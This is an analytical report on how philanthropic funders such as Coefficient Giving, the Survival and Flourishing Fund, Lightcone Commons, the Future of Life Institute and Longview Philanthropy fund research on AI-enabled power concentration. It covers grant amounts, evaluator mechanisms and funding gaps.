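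The 2026 grant to Epoch may pay for more structural research than any other grant. It is more than double the total Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much of the money is for economics. A tenth would be $6.8 million, more than the whole public round on extreme power concentration. But research on the economics of AI can mean measuring how fast businesses adopt it, which may reveal little about who ends up in control.

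Neither Forethought nor the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, appears among the 25 entries. Their absence is weak evidence about Coefficient Giving's interest in them, because it could have funded either at another time or helped in another way. For example, Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* reports that Coefficient Giving evaluated and endorsed the organisation and was recommending it to donors in its network. If a donor gave directly to Forethought on that recommendation, the money might never appear in Coefficient Giving's records.

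Forethought wanted $2.4 million to maintain its baseline budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. The $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment organisation, is 41 times the larger request. This doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving values alignment that much more highly, because Forethought mainly needs researchers, while a technical laboratory may also need a lot of computing power. But it suggests that research on power isn't small for lack of money. Forethought's larger request is less than 0.5% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has to commit in a year.

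Neglectedness can count for or against funding work on power, depending on how broadly a funder defines the problem. Smith asked Berger why the organisation didn't invest more in American democracy, given that a functioning democracy had made Silicon Valley's fortunes possible. Berger replied that it does spend on the United States, but that the subject is less neglected than others. Research on how AI could help someone overthrow a democracy would count as much more neglected, because so few people work on it, so a funder using this criterion may favour it over support for the courts and newspapers that would have to resist a coup.

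### The global health call

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which closed on 21 August 2026, offered $10–30 million for work on how AI might change health and incomes, especially in poor countries. Coefficient Giving particularly wanted people who were new to the subject. Arizona State University passed the call on to its researchers in *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

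Several of its example projects concern structural change:

- A think tank could track AI's effects on jobs, hours and pay every quarter in industries such as call centres and outsourced software, for $100,000 to $1 million.
- Researchers could spend 12 to 18 months studying how poor countries might replace lost taxes on labour, for a similar amount.
- A small team could work inside a government to redesign cash payments for people whose jobs AI disrupts, for more than $1 million.

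The tax project is related to the intelligence curse but addresses a different danger. Coefficient Giving's staff worry that governments will lack the money for health and welfare when fewer people earn wages, while Drago and Laine worry that governments will have plenty of money but no reason to spend it on their citizens. A successful tax on capital would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because government revenue would no longer depend on people having work. A researcher could study both effects with the same grant, but the call covers only the first.

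Mousa (2026) announced the call in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* and explained that a separate fund covers work mainly about catastrophe. Mousa and colleagues judge proposals by their expected effect on health and prosperity, and are unlikely to fund research without a clear route to practical results. Questions about political influence therefore fit awkwardly in both programmes. An applicant who asks whether citizens could still remove a government in an automated economy has to present the research as a way either to prevent catastrophe or to raise incomes.

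The $10–30 million was a planned amount, which can change after applications arrive. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving promised about $8–10 million for projects such as fact-checking tools and tests of whether AI models reason honestly. That work could have helped counter the "epistemic interference" described in Hadshar's profile. Applications closed on 6 February 2026. Nineteen days later, the organisation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

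### The strategy researchers who left

Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving in 2025. Berger describes them as among the longest-serving staff working on big-picture AI strategy. Davidson went to Forethought and was the lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*. Cotra went to METR, which evaluates AI models, and Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic.

Berger was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that other organisations could now support such work. He called Forethought and METR excellent places for it, and noted that Coefficient Giving could fund some of it there. He also said that much more work is needed to turn a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety into a plan for spending money, and that Coefficient Giving increasingly needed researchers who could do that. Rebuilding an AI research team was a possible priority for 2026.

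Oliver Habryka, who announced the new fund Lightcone Commons, is more critical. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), he argues that Coefficient Giving used to stay on course because many of its staff split their time between making grants and publishing research on priorities. He says the staff have "completely stopped" publishing their ideas, and that nobody there now writes a blog like those of Carlsmith or Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive.

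"Completely" is too strong, since Muehlhauser's post and Berger's letter both explain some of the thinking behind the grants. But they deal mostly with how to find projects and spend money well, and neither is an attempt to settle whether coups, gradual disempowerment or loss of control deserves the most attention. Outsiders could once read a staff member's argument on such a question and try to refute it. Now they have to infer more of the organisation's view from its grants, whose titles are often just "general support".

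Davidson's move also changed who can decide to study power. Forethought can take up a question that Coefficient Giving's staff think unimportant and publish the results without a grantmaker's approval. In an endorsement on Forethought's website, Carlsmith says he values it partly for noticing when the field's priorities might be wrong. Forethought still depends partly on Coefficient Giving, whose staff recommend it to donors and could stop.

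## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: evaluators' estimates turned into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spends much less than Coefficient Giving and relies on rotating outside evaluators rather than permanent staff. Since 2024 it has chosen some evaluators for their commitment to freedom or fairness, partly because AI could concentrate authority or create monopolies. In 2025, applicants who said their work served either value received $15.42 million, or 45% of that year's grant round. Groups that mainly study power received about $1 million.

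### From application to grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, the S-Process, begins with small early payments called Speculation Grants. Everyone who applies to the fund is automatically considered for one. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the Speculators who approve these requests. The fund says that over 95% of the applications its evaluators assessed in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. The share among all applicants is lower, because most of those who are turned down at this stage never reach the evaluators. An evaluator can add an application that no Speculator backed, but this is rare.

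An organisation keeps its early funding even if the evaluators later recommend less. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Center for AI Safety received $433,911 in early funding, and the evaluators then recommended $289,000. If the evaluators recommend more, the early funding counts towards the total.

Next, the evaluators skim every application that has a Speculation Grant and study some closely. For each organisation, they draw a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do, given how much the organisation already has. The curve usually slopes downwards, because organisations spend their first money on what matters most. The evaluators then discuss the applications together and revise their curves.

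Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each evaluator direct one more dollar. The fund's software combines the two sets of curves into a list of grants. In 2024 and 2025, Tallinn could make some final adjustments.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 to divide between two organisations. She values the first dollar to X at 10, and this falls in a straight line to 0 when X has $200,000. She values the first dollar to Y at 5, falling to 0 at $100,000. If *x* and *y* are the grants in thousands of dollars, the value of the next dollar is:

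- 10 − *x*/20 for X
- 5 − *y*/20 for Y

She does the most good by making these equal, because if one were higher, she could do more good by moving a dollar to it from the other. Setting them equal gives *x* − *y* = 100, and her budget gives *x* + *y* = 200, so X gets $150,000 and Y gets $50,000. The next dollar to either would then be worth 2.5.

X gets all of the first $100,000, because each of those dollars is worth more there than the first dollar would be at Y. After that she splits the money evenly, since both curves fall at the same rate.

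Tallinn's curves work the same way. If X and Y were evaluators and he valued them like this, one would control $150,000 and the other $50,000.

Giving evaluators separate budgets helps projects that only one of them likes. Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each. The first values the first dollar given to a study of gradual disempowerment at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to 0 at $100,000. The other two think the study is worthless. All three value a popular training programme at 4 per dollar, however much it receives. If they pooled their money and averaged their valuations, the study's first dollar would score 3.3, less than the programme's 4, and the study would get nothing. With separate budgets, the first evaluator gives the study $60,000, stopping when another dollar would be worth no more to her there than in the programme.

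The fund says it designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. It also gives some money to a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves.

Evaluators can exploit this system by leaving a project to a colleague they expect to fund it and spending elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and was an evaluator for the fund in 2024 and 2025, thinks a similar system can be gamed somewhat, but not without making it obvious (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). In the published results, an evaluator who gave a group nothing may still have liked it and expected others to fund it.

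### How much Tallinn decides

The fund's website describes its funders' priorities as a guide, and evaluators can support work outside them. But Tallinn affects the result at almost every stage. Speculators consider his priorities when they approve requests. The fund draws up its list of possible evaluators with its funders, and Tallinn decides how much to trust each one. He can also make grants that the process did not recommend. Evaluators have a lot of freedom over individual grants, but Tallinn largely determines how much money each one controls.

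In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn explained his policies and made a commitment for 2020–2024. He has also published yearly overviews of his giving. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes Tallinn's approach as recruiting people he respects who hold quite different views and giving them a lot of latitude. Most of the money goes to work on aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI. The rest has gone to causes as varied as research on extending life and legal rights for rivers.

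Tallinn and the fund seem strongly interested in practical controls on AI companies, judging by the projects they have singled out. The fund is advertising a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies would check each other's models for security risks before release. Tallinn, who has also invested in AI companies, will contribute at least $5 million. In 2024 the fund ran a $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips. The inspections and the hardware could both make a secret power grab harder, although the fund doesn't present them that way in its announcements.

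### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund created two special tracks with three evaluators each, alongside a Main Track with six. Its document *S-Process Tracks* defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't determine people's chances in life when this could be avoided. The fund worries that AI will make it easier to control people and help those with an advantage to entrench it.

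Both tracks cover some structural risks and many other topics. In 2026 the Freedom Track was for work on free speech, privacy, private property and the independence of self-governing territories. The Fairness Track covered monopolies in advanced AI, discrimination, and access to AI for most of the world's population. A study of how soldiers might resist an AI-enabled coup would fit the Freedom Track, but so would support for new cities with their own laws. In 2024 the Freedom evaluators recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, and at least two of the fund's evaluators publicly disagreed with that grant.

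The fund uses separate evaluators because it believes that a group needing agreement from both the left and the right can neglect values that one side tends to champion, even when those values would benefit everyone. It wanted evaluators who strongly believed in each value, but it did not intend either track to support left-wing or right-wing causes in general.

The first year's results suggest that the Fairness evaluators changed which organisations received funding. Of the $2.26 million they directed, $2.10 million (93%) went to organisations that received nothing from the Main or Freedom evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). About half of the track's money went to university groups, including Brown University's AI Governance Lab. In 2025, only 28% of the Fairness money went to organisations that neither other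 track supported.

A proposal about freedom or fairness still has to get past the Speculators, who don't specialise in either track. According to a copy of the fund's rules on Longterm Wiki, a Speculator's budget changes as the fund settles earlier grants. Speculators may therefore prefer applicants they expect the evaluators to like. But the fund asks them to keep the tracks' aims in mind, since a proposal it would once have rejected might now succeed.

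### Where the 2025 money went

The evaluators recommended $34.33 million in 2025, up from $19.01 million in 2024. Almost all of the growth came from the Freedom Track and the Main Track.

| Who recommended the grants | Evaluators | 2024 | 2025 plan | 2025 result | 2025 average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78m | $6–12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29m | $2–4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
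| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26m | $2–4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |
| Average of all evaluators | (simulated) | $1.69m | none | $3.58m | |

On average, a Freedom evaluator directed almost eight times as much money as a Fairness evaluator. Tallinn's curves for the evaluators are the most likely reason, though the fund didn't publish them. His final adjustments may also have contributed.

Matching pledges probably raised the Freedom total too. Under a matching pledge, Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors. Applicants who accepted one got a boost in the S-Process calculation, because each of Tallinn's dollars would bring in outside money. Two of the Freedom evaluators' favourite groups took nearly all their money as matching pledges, so the fund may have paid out less than the table shows.

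Much of the Freedom money went to general AI safety groups. The largest amount, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Another $1.0 million went to PIBBSS, a research organisation that studies intelligence in biological and social systems, and $749,000 went to a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation.

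MIRI may have depended on the Freedom evaluators because two of its leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were on the Main Track that year and presumably could not recommend their own employer. The Main evaluators gave MIRI only $46,000.

Applicants could flag their work for either track or both. Those who chose the Freedom Track, alone or with the Fairness Track, received $11.82 million from all evaluators combined. At least $2.17 million of the Freedom evaluators' $13.99 million must therefore have gone to applicants who had not asked for that track. The true figure is probably higher, because other evaluators would have funded some of the Freedom Track applications. The fund acknowledged that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the division had become less meaningful.

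ACS Research, a Prague group some of whose members co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, received $706,000. The Freedom evaluators recommended $689,000 of it and the Main evaluators $17,000. The total included a $306,000 matching pledge that paid $1.50 for each dollar ACS raised elsewhere, so ACS had to raise $204,000 to collect the full pledge.

This grant was 11 times the $64,000 that ACS received in 2024. The increase may not reflect much greater interest in gradual disempowerment among the evaluators, even though the paper on that subject appeared between the two rounds. MIRI's grant grew about 30-fold over the same period, and the Freedom evaluators had more than four times as much to spend. ACS also received general support, which it could use for other research.

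### How much of the round was structural

The structural share of the 2025 round could be 46% or 3%, depending on which grants count.

| What counts as structural | Amount | Share of 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that the Freedom and Fairness evaluators recommended | $15.79m | 46% |
| Applications flagged for freedom, fairness or both | $15.42m | 45% |
| ACS, Forethought, the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Effective Institutions Project and the Plurality Institute | $1.48m | 4.3% |
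| ACS, Forethought and the AI & Democracy Foundation | $1.00m | 2.9% |

The 45% figure depends on how applicants described their own work. A flag brought extra attention from three evaluators and didn't rule out money from anyone else, so applicants had little reason not to use one. Applications flagged for both values received $10.71 million, more than two-thirds of the money that went to flagged applications.

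The 2.9% figure covers groups for which power, democracy or the loss of human influence is a main subject. It leaves out any work on power at larger organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which received $756,000 and where some researchers may study who controls advanced AI. But it includes the whole grant to ACS, which also works on other subjects. The 4.3% figure adds the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions, and the Plurality Institute, which studies technology for cooperation and democracy. The true share is probably much closer to these two figures than to 45%.

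Other classifications don't separate this subject from the rest of AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, sorted 89 recipients into cause areas based on their websites and put 86% of the money under AI. Readers can't tell from that total how much went to research on coups and how much to tests of a model's honesty.

The special tracks seem to have mattered a lot to the three groups in the narrowest definition. Freedom and Fairness evaluators supplied about 90% of the groups' $1.00 million, although they controlled only 46% of the round. The Main evaluators gave the groups $83,000, or 0.6% of the money they directed. The Main evaluators might have given more if the special tracks hadn't existed, so the groups would not necessarily have lost 90% of their funding. Still, the difference is large enough that the fund's choice of evaluators matters to researchers who study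 power.

The Fairness Track gave these three groups 12% of its money, mostly through one grant of $195,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation, while the Freedom Track gave them 5%. But the Fairness evaluators had much less money to direct. If they had directed as much as the Freedom evaluators and kept the same preferences, they would have given the three groups about $1.65 million.

Forethought, which studies AI-enabled coups, needed $2.4 million for its baseline budget and received $103,000. The Main evaluators gave the largest part, $66,000, and the Freedom evaluators gave $6,000. The Freedom evaluators may not have wanted to fund research on coups, or they may have expected Forethought to find money elsewhere.

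Tallinn doesn't fund everything the evaluators consider worthwhile. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the evaluators would have recommended with more money, so that other donors can use their work to fund groups that missed out.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026, including $14–28 million in its main round. It now expects that round alone to distribute $63.64 million, after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that every round from the second half of 2022 to 2024 exceeded its estimate, and the 2025 round did too.

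ACS is due to receive up to $1.58 million. Tallinn is giving $730,000 plus a $228,000 matching pledge, and Moskovitz is giving $622,000. The AI & Democracy Foundation is due to receive up to $354,000, all from Tallinn. Forethought isn't on the list, though it may not have applied. Together the three groups get 3.0% of the round, almost the same share as in 2025, though the dollar amount nearly doubled.

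The Effective Institutions Project did much better, with up to $2.19 million, of which Moskovitz is providing $1.72 million. This grant raised the share going to the five groups in the wider definition from 4.3% to 6.5%, even though the Plurality Institute isn't on the 2026 list.

Moskovitz supported ACS and the Effective Institutions Project through the fund's evaluators rather than through Coefficient Giving's staff, but this doesn't show that the staff had rejected either organisation.

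The fund also planned three themed rounds worth $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, with results due by the end of November. None focuses on power concentration, but the self-enhancement round addresses a concern close to gradual disempowerment. Its organisers want people to become more capable so that they can keep pace with AI economically instead of being replaced by it. Kulveit and colleagues would prefer to measure and protect human influence through institutions, so a grant for intelligence enhancement could count as structural in its aim, but its method would not be structural.

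### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, uses essentially the same method but lets more donors take part. Donors rank the evaluators they trust, or rank projects directly, and the evaluators rank projects. According to Habryka, two donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose the first has $2 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the second has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. The first donor pays about $67,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays about $33,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

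At the launch, Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. He plans a new round every three months. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes another 3%. Evaluators therefore earn more if donors trust them, which could discourage them from backing ideas that donors find strange.

Some changes should help researchers with unusual proposals. Evaluators consider applicants without a Speculation Grant on equal terms with those who have one, and an evaluator can recommend somebody who never applied. Nobody can veto a grant that another donor wants to make.

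But Habryka also dropped the special tracks, which he considers too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. His choice of evaluators isn't neutral either, since he selects everyone except those a donor brings in. The seven people he had confirmed for the first round included Soares, Mowshowitz and Habryka himself. Some of them may care a lot about concentrated power, but unlike the evaluators on the fund's special tracks, none is specifically responsible for seeking out work on it.

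A donor who wants more research on power can fill this gap fairly cheaply. Habryka welcomes anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, and donors can bring their own evaluators. A donor worried about coups could bring a specialist, and other donors could choose to follow the specialist's recommendations.

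## The Future of Life Institute: its 2024 call on power concentration and the 13 awards

The Future of Life Institute opened a call for proposals on AI and power concentration in the summer of 2024 and made 13 awards. This is almost certainly the $4 million round that 80,000 Hours described in September 2025 as the only public one it knew of. Longview Philanthropy later ran a larger call in 2026. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, so it might favour researchers who share its views. Most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, who has no say in how the institute spends it.

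### What the institute asked for

In the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, power can mean owning or exploiting a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials. It can also mean controlling what the public sees and hears, or holding political authority. The institute argued that power has historically involved some combination of these.

The institute feared that governments would use AI to watch their citizens and manipulate public debate, or that AI companies would become monopolies more powerful than elected governments. Either would leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent", which is close to the intelligence curse that Drago and Laine described the following year. The same programme also covered the danger that AI systems might take control and leave no human in charge.

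Universities, charities and other nonprofits could apply for projects lasting up to three years. The institute expected to pay $100,000 to $500,000 per project and was also willing to give general support to organisations already working on the problem. Outside experts would review the proposals in confidence, and a panel would rank them.

The institute said it would probably reject several kinds of proposal:

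- Proposals that dismiss the rapid growth in AI's abilities, the need for safety, or known weaknesses such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Proposals that simply do more of what already exists to limit concentrated power, without addressing what is new about AI.
- Proposals that treat "democratization" as just making AI widely available.
- Proposals likely to transfer power from people to AI systems, even decentralised ones.
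- Proposals in which AI is neither a cause of the problem nor part of the solution.

The first rule could have kept out many people who study corporate power. Some critics of the technology industry think predictions of superhuman AI are exaggerated and make AI companies look more important than they are. They would agree with the institute that a few firms have too much power, but would have had little chance of a grant. The second rule was a problem for lawyers who think existing competition law would work well enough if agencies enforced it.

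The rule on democratisation reflects the institute's doubts about open-source AI. The institute noted that the big technology companies had become enormously powerful even though most core technology products already had open-source alternatives.

### The projects

Two awards paid for journalism. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other global dangers, planned to investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, and The Markup, which covers technology, planned to compile data on who controls AI development. They also planned to expand their Digital Democracy tools to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.

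Two teams set out to measure the problem. One is developing an index of how AI helps governments concentrate power, in both mature democracies and more authoritarian states. This range is useful because an index that covered only dictatorships would miss the early stage at which Hadshar thinks it may be best to intervene. The other team, Formation Research, studies "lock-in", in which a power structure becomes fixed for a very long time. It planned to forecast how likely different kinds of lock-in are and to create a benchmark for how much risk an AI system adds. These forecasts will be hard to check, since nobody can know that a regime is permanent until long after it takes over.

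The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law and AI took on the question of when American agencies should consider national security in antitrust cases about AI companies. A company facing a break-up can argue that its smaller successors would fall behind China. By setting clear rules, the institutes' framework might stop agencies from accepting that argument too easily, or it might give the company a recognised way to make it. Another legal project reviews laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance, drawing on research into terrorism and emergency powers to find weaknesses that somebody could exploit to concentrate power.

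The remaining three projects are technical. The Center for AI Safety planned to write its own call for proposals on safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download. People can often remove these safeguards by training the model a little further. If researchers could make that much harder, developers could share powerful models more widely with less risk of misuse. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, planned to simulate settings such as social media before an election and test defences against AI-powered manipulation.

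OpenMined, which develops privacy software, wanted to give publishers and other data owners more control. An AI company usually copies a publisher's articles to train a model, and the publisher can't take them back. In OpenMined's design, the articles stay on the publisher's own computers, which process each query. The publisher is paid for each one and can refuse any of them. This would give data owners some bargaining power for as long as AI companies need their material, but would do little for people who own no valuable data.

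The institute's summaries describe what the teams planned to do, so they are no guide to what the projects have achieved.

### The size of the awards

OpenMined received $1,661,750, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025). This is more than three times the top of the expected range and 42% of the $4 million on offer. According to the institute's *Formation Research* (2025), Formation Research received $80,300, which is below the bottom of the range. If the round stayed within $4 million, the other eleven awards averaged at most about $205,000.

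The Future of Life Institute also gave $350,000 to the Peace Research and Education Program. It published the page for this grant, *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025), one day after the other two grant pages, so the grant was probably part of the same round and may have been for the index of AI and government power.

Tax filings don't help much with the rest. The institute makes some grants through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity that acts as the legal grantor and takes the donor's recommendations on payments. Kindora's summary of the institute's filings, *Future of Life Institute*, lists $10 million for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with the purpose "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". The entry doesn't show who finally received the money.

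At least some of the recipients already had support from other large funders. OpenMined, which received the largest known award in this round, had support by April 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a much bigger funder then called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's reasons were unrelated to the round's focus on power. Its *OpenMined Software for AI Audits* describes a recommended $6 million grant for software that lets outsiders examine AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets. The Center for AI Safety, another recipient, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

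### Topics invited and topics funded

The institute suggested 13 topics and said applicants could propose others. Most of the suggested topics have no close match among the nine projects described above.

| Suggested topic | Closest project |
|---|---|
| "Public AI", developed outside ordinary companies and under more public control | None |
| AI assistants loyal to individuals, as a counterweight to companies | None |
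| Decentralising the governance of AI without spreading dangerous systems | OpenMined, loosely |
| When open source has reduced or increased concentration | None |
| Safe ways to release open models | Center for AI Safety |
| Redistribution beyond taxation, in a world where labour has no value | None |
| Incentives to share benefits instead of maximising profit | OpenMined, for data owners only |
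| Turning AI insights into products that meet human needs | None |
| Steering economic, cultural and political forces towards broad prosperity | None |
| New ways to find out what the public wants | None |
| Legal remedies for abuses of power in the AI sector | The antitrust framework, in part |
| Helping small pilot projects grow | None |
| Getting enough people to adopt decentralised tools | None |

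Six of the nine projects don't closely match anything on the list: both journalism projects, the index, the forecasts of lock-in, Mila's simulations and the review of surveillance. The other four awards may fill some of the gaps. The institute had also funded work on public preferences before, giving $150,000 in 2023 to a group that develops ways for people to make collective decisions about AI (Future of Life Institute, *Collective Intelligence Project*, 2023).

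The institute mostly asked for alternatives to concentrated power, such as public AI or new ways to share income, but many of the projects it chose aim to document the problem or warn of it. The institute says this is because it first wanted to learn who was working on the problem and how. It may also have received few good proposals for alternatives, or reviewers may have preferred projects with clearer results. Outsiders can't tell, because the institute hasn't published the rejected applications.

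Applicants brought their own subjects and the institute funded them, which is some evidence that a funder's list of topics doesn't determine what researchers study. The list of unwelcome proposals may have had more influence, because a whole group of critics could see from it that applying would be pointless.

Redistribution is probably the most important gap. The institute asked about it before Kulveit and colleagues or Drago and Laine published their work, but none of the nine projects addresses it.

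### Small prizes and public campaigns

Earlier in 2024, the institute had offered awards of $15,000 for designs of global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) defined AGI as a system that outperforms human experts at non-physical tasks in many fields. Applicants had to show how the world could remain stable with no AGI projects, one global project, or several under monitoring. A single global project would itself concentrate a great deal of power, and Jones acknowledged that it wasn't yet clear how such an institution would win trust or avoid capture.

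Researchers could win the same amount for papers on how AI affects the United Nations' goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. The institute received 130 entries from 39 countries and chose 16, according to its *New $4 million grants program!*. The winning designs included a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and a global AGI agency. The 16 awards cost $240,000 in total, about a seventh of the OpenMined grant.

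A year later, the Future of Life Institute offered up to $5 million for organising the public, $1 million more than it had offered for work on power concentration. The institute argued in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* that lawmakers underestimate how worried people are about AI. It wanted experienced organisers and was open to paying for large protests. Recipients planned to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece, train parents to press for AI safety laws, and find out which Buddhist groups might get involved. One grant supports efforts to prevent superintelligence and build acceptance of an international moratorium on scaling up AI.

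These are mostly campaigns, but some are directly relevant to structural risk. For example, unions that organise early could use their members' bargaining power to win protections before AI weakens it.

### Buterin's gift

The institute was small until 2021. Its income never exceeded $3.3 million a year between 2014 and 2020, according to the tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Elon Musk paid for its first academic grants. In 2021 it reported $670.5 million in contributions, presumably nearly all from Buterin. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes his gift as unconditional and says that part of it serves as an endowment.

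Much of that money soon left the institute's accounts. Its *2023 financial statement* shows an investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022 and $372.7 million in grants to other charities that year. Kindora lists a $162.6 million grant to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation led by the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The foundation is separate from the fund Lightcone Commons. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but the institute must have made it in 2022, the only year it spent that much.

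The Lightcone Foundation now pays for much of the institute's work. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a $21.05 million payment to the institute, which received $21.14 million in contributions in 2024. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* put that year's income from individual and new donors at $85,000, which is about the difference between the two figures. More than 99% of the institute's 2024 donations therefore seem to have come from a foundation it had set up with its own money.

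The institute's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Kindora lists the Lightcone Foundation's assets at $174.4 million. If the foundation covered the institute's whole budget at the 2025 rate, without investment gains, it would run out of money in less than four years. The foundation also supports other organisations, so the institute may eventually have to raise much more from new donors or cut back.

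Grants to charities made up $26.7 million of the 2025 spending. Manifund's figure of $7.08 million for that year covers eight grants. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* also lists eight, but leaves out grants made through calls for proposals. If all $26.7 million went to AI safety, adding it to Manifund's table would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the field in 2025 from 72% to 69%.

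Some of the largest grants in the filings went to news and information. Kindora lists three payments from the institute to the Improve the News Foundation, totaling $8.3 million, and two from the Lightcone Foundation, totaling $8.0 million. The stated purposes include better "truth-finding tools". The institute counts control of public attention as a form of power, so its biggest investment in the subject may be outside the power concentration round.

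### Campaigning and the choice of grants

Buterin has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions. Jaan Tallinn, one of its five directors, has also donated to it and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the two funders' money comes largely from different people. Because the institute had little need to raise funds, its directors and staff could choose power concentration as a subject without persuading a donor that it mattered.

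That independence also gives the institute's own opinions more weight. It campaigns against the race to build AGI, and the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) cites that race as a reason its mission has become more urgent. Applicants to the power concentration round had to be broadly consistent with its vision, and people who thought the race was mostly hype were unlikely to qualify. The institute still seems to have accepted a wide range of work from those who qualified. None of the nine projects described argues for a halt to AI development, and the journalists and antitrust lawyers could reach conclusions the institute dislikes.

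The connection with campaigning is clearer in grants made outside the round. The institute promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", and it gave $550,000 to a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). It also gave $487,000 for reporting on AI, including the relationship between governments and big technology companies. The institute disclaims any editorial control over this reporting in its *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026).

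The Future of Life Institute doesn't accept unsolicited requests, according to its *Grantmaking work*. Besides its calls, it offers fellowships and funds collaborations that directly support its own projects. It has allocated all the money in the power concentration round, so a researcher with a new question about power would have to wait for another call or interest the institute's staff in a collaboration.

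## Longview Philanthropy: a 2026 call devoted to extreme power concentration

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, ran a call for proposals in 2026 on how AI could let a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. The call closed on 2 July. It offered larger grants for shorter projects than the Future of Life Institute's 2024 round on the same subject. Longview wanted useful results within months and discouraged work on existing inequalities, so the call suits research on power grabs better than research on slow institutional change.

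### What a donor adviser does

A donor adviser finds and investigates grants for people who have money to give but lack the time or expertise to choose well. Longview Philanthropy offers this service to anyone who gives more than $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Clients can pay recipients directly or contribute to one of Longview's funds.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes its grant process. Staff draw up a long list of projects. For the most promising ones, they ask what would happen without the grant and why it might fail. They recommend a grant if at least two of them consider it exceptional. The donor receives a written report that includes the best case against the grant and some numerical predictions to check later. If the donor approves, Longview examines the recipient's governance and legal status, helps transfer the money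 and follows the project's progress.

The donor makes the final decision, but mostly chooses from options that Longview's staff have written. A client who has never heard of secretly loyal AI could fund research on it because two grantmakers liked a proposal. Staff have more control over the Frontier AI Fund, whose grants they choose themselves. In its first nine months, to September 2025, the fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers its report on those grants to people who might donate more than $100,000.

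Longview directed about $100 million to all its causes between 2018 and 2024, and more than $70 million in 2025, according to its 2026 job notice *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*. An earlier notice, *Head of Development Operations*, forecast just over $60 million for 2025. That forecast covered other catastrophic risks as well as AI, so the usual figure of $60 million for Longview's AI safety grants that year may be too high. According to Manifund's figures, Longview directed $177 million to AI alone in the first half of 2026, about as much as it had directed to all causes in the previous eight years.

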